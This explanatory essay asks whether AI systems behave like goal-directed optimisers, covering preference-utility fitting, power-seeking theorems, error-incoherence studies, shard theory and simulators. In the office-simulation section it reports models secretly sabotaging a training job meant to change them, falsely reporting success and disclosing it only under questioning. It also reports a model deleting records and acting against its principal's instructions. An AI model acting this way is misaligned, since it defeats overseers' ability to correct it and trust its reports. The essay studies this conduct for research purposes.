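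P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve falls below z. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about a sample and tested whether the fitted utilities predicted the rest. Suppose every variance is 0.5, and a model prefers X to Y 84% of the time and Y to Z 84% of the time. Utilities of 1, 0 and −1 for X, Y and Z fit these choices and predict that the model will prefer X to Z 98% of the time.

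The formula fitted more capable models better. Cycles, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead of offering pairs of outcomes, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Simple probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations.

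These results make it harder to dismiss stated preferences as noise, but a consistent ranking is not the same as a goal. If researchers asked a model which of two cities has more people, a similar formula would fit its answers very well, but that wouldn't show that the model wants cities to grow. Being able to read the ranking with a probe also doesn't show that the ranking affects the model's actions. The result for open-ended questions is more relevant, but those answers involved no trade-off for the model and had no consequences.

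The format may also create some of the consistency it measures. A model that always picks the first option, regardless of content, appears indifferent when the researchers average over both orders of the options, although it may not have weighed the outcomes at all. A stronger test would be to fit the utilities to stated choices, then give the model tools and a long task, and check whether the utilities predict which outcome it works towards.

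### Most objectives favour keeping options open

If a system optimises, we can predict some of its behaviour without knowing its objective. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that for most reward functions, the best policy tends to keep options open.

Suppose the courier reaches a fork. The left path leads to a shed, where someone will switch it off for good. The right path leads to a square, from which it can go to any of three houses and stay there. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the shed and the three houses in 24 ways. The shed has the highest reward in six of these and a house has it in the other 18, so the best policy turns right in three-quarters of cases. The proportion is the same for any four different rewards. "Most reward functions" means most of these reassignments. A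 courier that avoids the shed does so because more options lie the other way, without any special aversion to being switched off.

The 2021 theorems assume an optimal policy in a fully observed world with a finite number of states, and rewards that depend on the state. The results about long-run options also need a discount factor close to 1, because a system that gives most weight to the next step gains little from options it could use later. The preference for the square can disappear if the reward depends on something other than the state. Suppose it depends on the exact sequence of commands the robot gives its motors, and the robot can still give three different commands in the shed, where they have no effect. Each turn at the fork then leads to three sequences, so each turn is best in half of the reassignments and neither is preferred.

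Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing the numbers that specify its target changes its choice. A search program easily meets this condition, because if its owner swaps the scores of its destination and another place, it will go to the other place instead. The result also covers satisficers, quantilisers and programs that use a softmax, which don't always take the best option.

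A trained policy may not meet the condition. If a network has learned to turn left at every fork, it contains no reward to change, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The training process may be retargetable instead, since developers can change the reward and train a new network that goes elsewhere. But this works only if training explores enough to find the other places. Even then, the theorem counts all the reassignments equally, while developers choose rewards deliberately: for example, an owner who wants the robot to return to the shed at night can reward that.

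A language-model agent that follows written instructions is closer to a retargetable decision-maker, because a user can change its goal with a sentence. It is reasonable to expect such an agent to often find it useful to keep its access to files and tools, if it follows the instructions competently and its training hasn't made it willing to give up that access. The theorems can't establish either condition.

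### Are the mistakes consistent?

If a capable system pursued the wrong objective, its mistakes should point in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested whether they do. The researchers had each model answer the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

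Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance (variance ÷ error). It is 0% if the model makes the same mistake every time.

In the programming tasks, the researchers recorded whether the model's code passed each automatic test. If it passes a test on 60% of runs, the error is 0.4, bias² is 0.4² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.24, so error-incoherence is 60%. Two models with the same pass rate over 100 tests can have very different scores:

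| Model's results | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90 tests every time and always fails the other 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test on 90% of runs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For multiple-choice questions, the paper mainly uses a version based on the KL divergence. A version based on squared errors gave the same pattern.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. On the software repairs, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. In an example that the researchers chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched on almost every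 attempt between two answers to a question about being disconnected.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million weights to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. According to the paper, the networks learned the correct objective before they could follow it reliably over many steps.

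Combining answers makes errors more consistent. In tests on o4-mini, averaging groups of answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to group size and left the bias about the same. If bias² and variance are equal to begin with, averaging 32 answers reduces error-incoherence from 50% to 3%. An agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They still regard badly specified training objectives as a serious danger and argue that their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

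### What the study's critics dispute

Critics mostly accepted that error-incoherence rises with task length, but disputed what this means. The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the technical definition has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 100%, even though it would hardly ever make a mistake. A broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would score 0%. The post adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones.

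One of the researchers agreed in a reply that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain that finding. To check, the researchers divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. A model that is unsure may both reason for longer and give more varied answers. On some questions, short arguments may also support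 only one answer, while longer ones can support several.

Even if length is the cause, a system with a stable goal could show the same trend. Suppose a courier always plans the best route but takes a wrong turn at 1% of junctions. The courier makes no mistakes on 90% of ten-junction routes, but on only 37% of hundred-junction routes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) predicts that variance in long tasks will grow faster than it would if slips were independent, because an agent that has become confused tends to stay confused. Rising variance is therefore evidence against reliable optimisation over long tasks, but it can't show whether an agent lacks a stable goal or pursues one clumsily.

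The method also works only when the right answer is known. If a model behaved perfectly in tests and pursued a different goal elsewhere, the tests would contain no errors to analyse. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is of little use for studying hidden or open-ended goals.

### Habits and characters as rival descriptions

Shard theory, which Pope and Turner proposed in 2022, describes a trained system as a collection of influences on its decisions. Each influence, or shard, forms because it helped earn reward in certain situations, and becomes active in similar ones. One shard might favour making tests pass, and another might favour warning people about danger. Shards can involve planning, but they don't all have to share a single objective.

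Language models first learn to predict text by many different writers. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that they are therefore best understood as simulating characters. The text so far suggests who is speaking, and the model continues as that character would. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely, but a story or a role in the prompt can still lead the model to simulate others.

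The three descriptions often agree about ordinary behaviour, so researchers need to change the situation in ways that separate them:

| Change | Optimiser with one stable goal | Context-triggered habits | Simulated character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual way to reach the goal | It finds another way | It may stop or repeat itself, unless the obstacle triggers another habit | It reacts as the character would |
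| Remove a familiar cue but keep the consequences | No change | The behaviour may disappear | Little change if the role stays the same |
| Change the character's history but keep the consequences | No change | Change only if the history contains a trigger | The behaviour changes |

The experiments on o3 and its grader fit the optimiser column fairly well, because changing what the model believed about rewards changed what it did. Results from simulated office work are more mixed.

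In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 frontier models 20 times each as agents in a fictional AI laboratory. The agent had to run a training job that would remove a model's internal representations related to introspection. According to the files it could read, the agent had already objected to the plan, and the project leader had overruled it and restricted where it could post.

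In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered cancelling the job in its written reasoning, but rejected the idea because the team would notice and restart it. The model then found that the job would load a stored file without checking it. It created a file full of zeros, so the training appeared to succeed but removed nothing, and it reported a routine success. It admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions.

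The optimiser model works well within that run. The agent compared actions by their likely results and found a way round an obstacle. Its aim was also fairly stable across runs, since Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the job in 19 of 20. It did so secretly in 11 of those runs and disclosed the interference in the other eight. A system can therefore behave differently between runs and still have a consistent aim.

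The other models' results weaken the argument that capable agents in general pursue one such goal. Ten of them never interfered secretly in 200 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so once. Open interference was more common, occurring in 13 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and five of 20 for Claude Opus 4.8. An instrumental argument alone would not predict these differences, because the models had the same task and similar opportunities. The differences could come from what training taught each model to care about, or from which character the prompt brought out.

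The scenario also gave Gemini a character to play, describing it as the team's informal technical lead after two months on the project and including messages that recorded its earlier objections. An agent might resist the plan because that fits the story, even if it hadn't cared about the plan beforehand. Researchers could test this explanation by deleting the objections from the files and leaving the job and its consequences unchanged. An agent with a stable goal of protecting introspection should still interfere, while one playing a character would have less reason to.

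A second scenario fits context-triggered habits better. The founder of a failing company asked GPT-5.5 to help close it down, and the files showed a suspicious $35,000 payment to his own account. In one run, the model sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, wrote a reply that left out the payment, and deleted the payment from a spreadsheet. When the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes to imply that the payment had been approved, it refused. All four requests served the same cover-up, so an agent that judged them by the harm to investors would probably have objected sooner. A habit of refusing to forge official records explains why the model stopped at the minutes.

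In another run of the scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, passed information to the lawyer and, against the founder's instructions, warned the investors. Some of this variation may come from the model reading different documents. An observer could invent an objective that fits all three runs, with a large penalty for forged minutes and a smaller one for edited spreadsheets, but it would be useful only if it predicted the next run.

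Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for bad behaviour and used some of the models, particularly Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, to adjust the laboratory scenario. Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs but can't reliably rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to tell whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

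The rival descriptions are compatible. A simulated character can have a goal and search skilfully for ways to achieve it, and a context-triggered shard can start a long plan. In such cases, the optimiser model may predict the rest of an episode well once the goal is clear, but predict poorly which goal will appear in the next one.

### Which predictions hold for which systems

How much the optimiser model predicts depends on what the system compares and when:

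| System | What receives a score, and when | Predictions that hold | Where the model misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search program, such as a chess engine or route planner | Moves or plans, at every decision | A new score changes the choice at once, and the program favours options that the score overrates | The search may miss the best option |
| Best-of-n sampling | Complete answers, after the model has written them | The program favours answers that the scorer overrates | It can't return an answer that the model never produces |
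| Q-learning network | Available actions, at every decision | The system takes the action with the highest learned value | New rewards have no effect without further training |
| Policy-gradient network | Behaviour, during training | Rewarded behaviour recurs in familiar situations | The network may follow the wrong cue in new ones |
| Sokoban network | Routes, inside the network as it plays | It plans around obstacles and usually finds short routes | It can choose a longer route that connects first, and it fails on large boards |
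| Leela's policy network without search | Moves, in the searches that supply its training targets | It plays strong moves and sometimes looks ahead | It can abandon a move that its own value function rates higher |
| Language model that answers directly | Answers, during training | Its answers resemble those that earned reward | It doesn't search for the best or most probable complete answer |
| Language-model agent that reasons in text | Behaviour, during training, and sometimes options in the text as it works | It can find ways round obstacles and exploit weak tests | Its aims and methods can change with the context and between runs |
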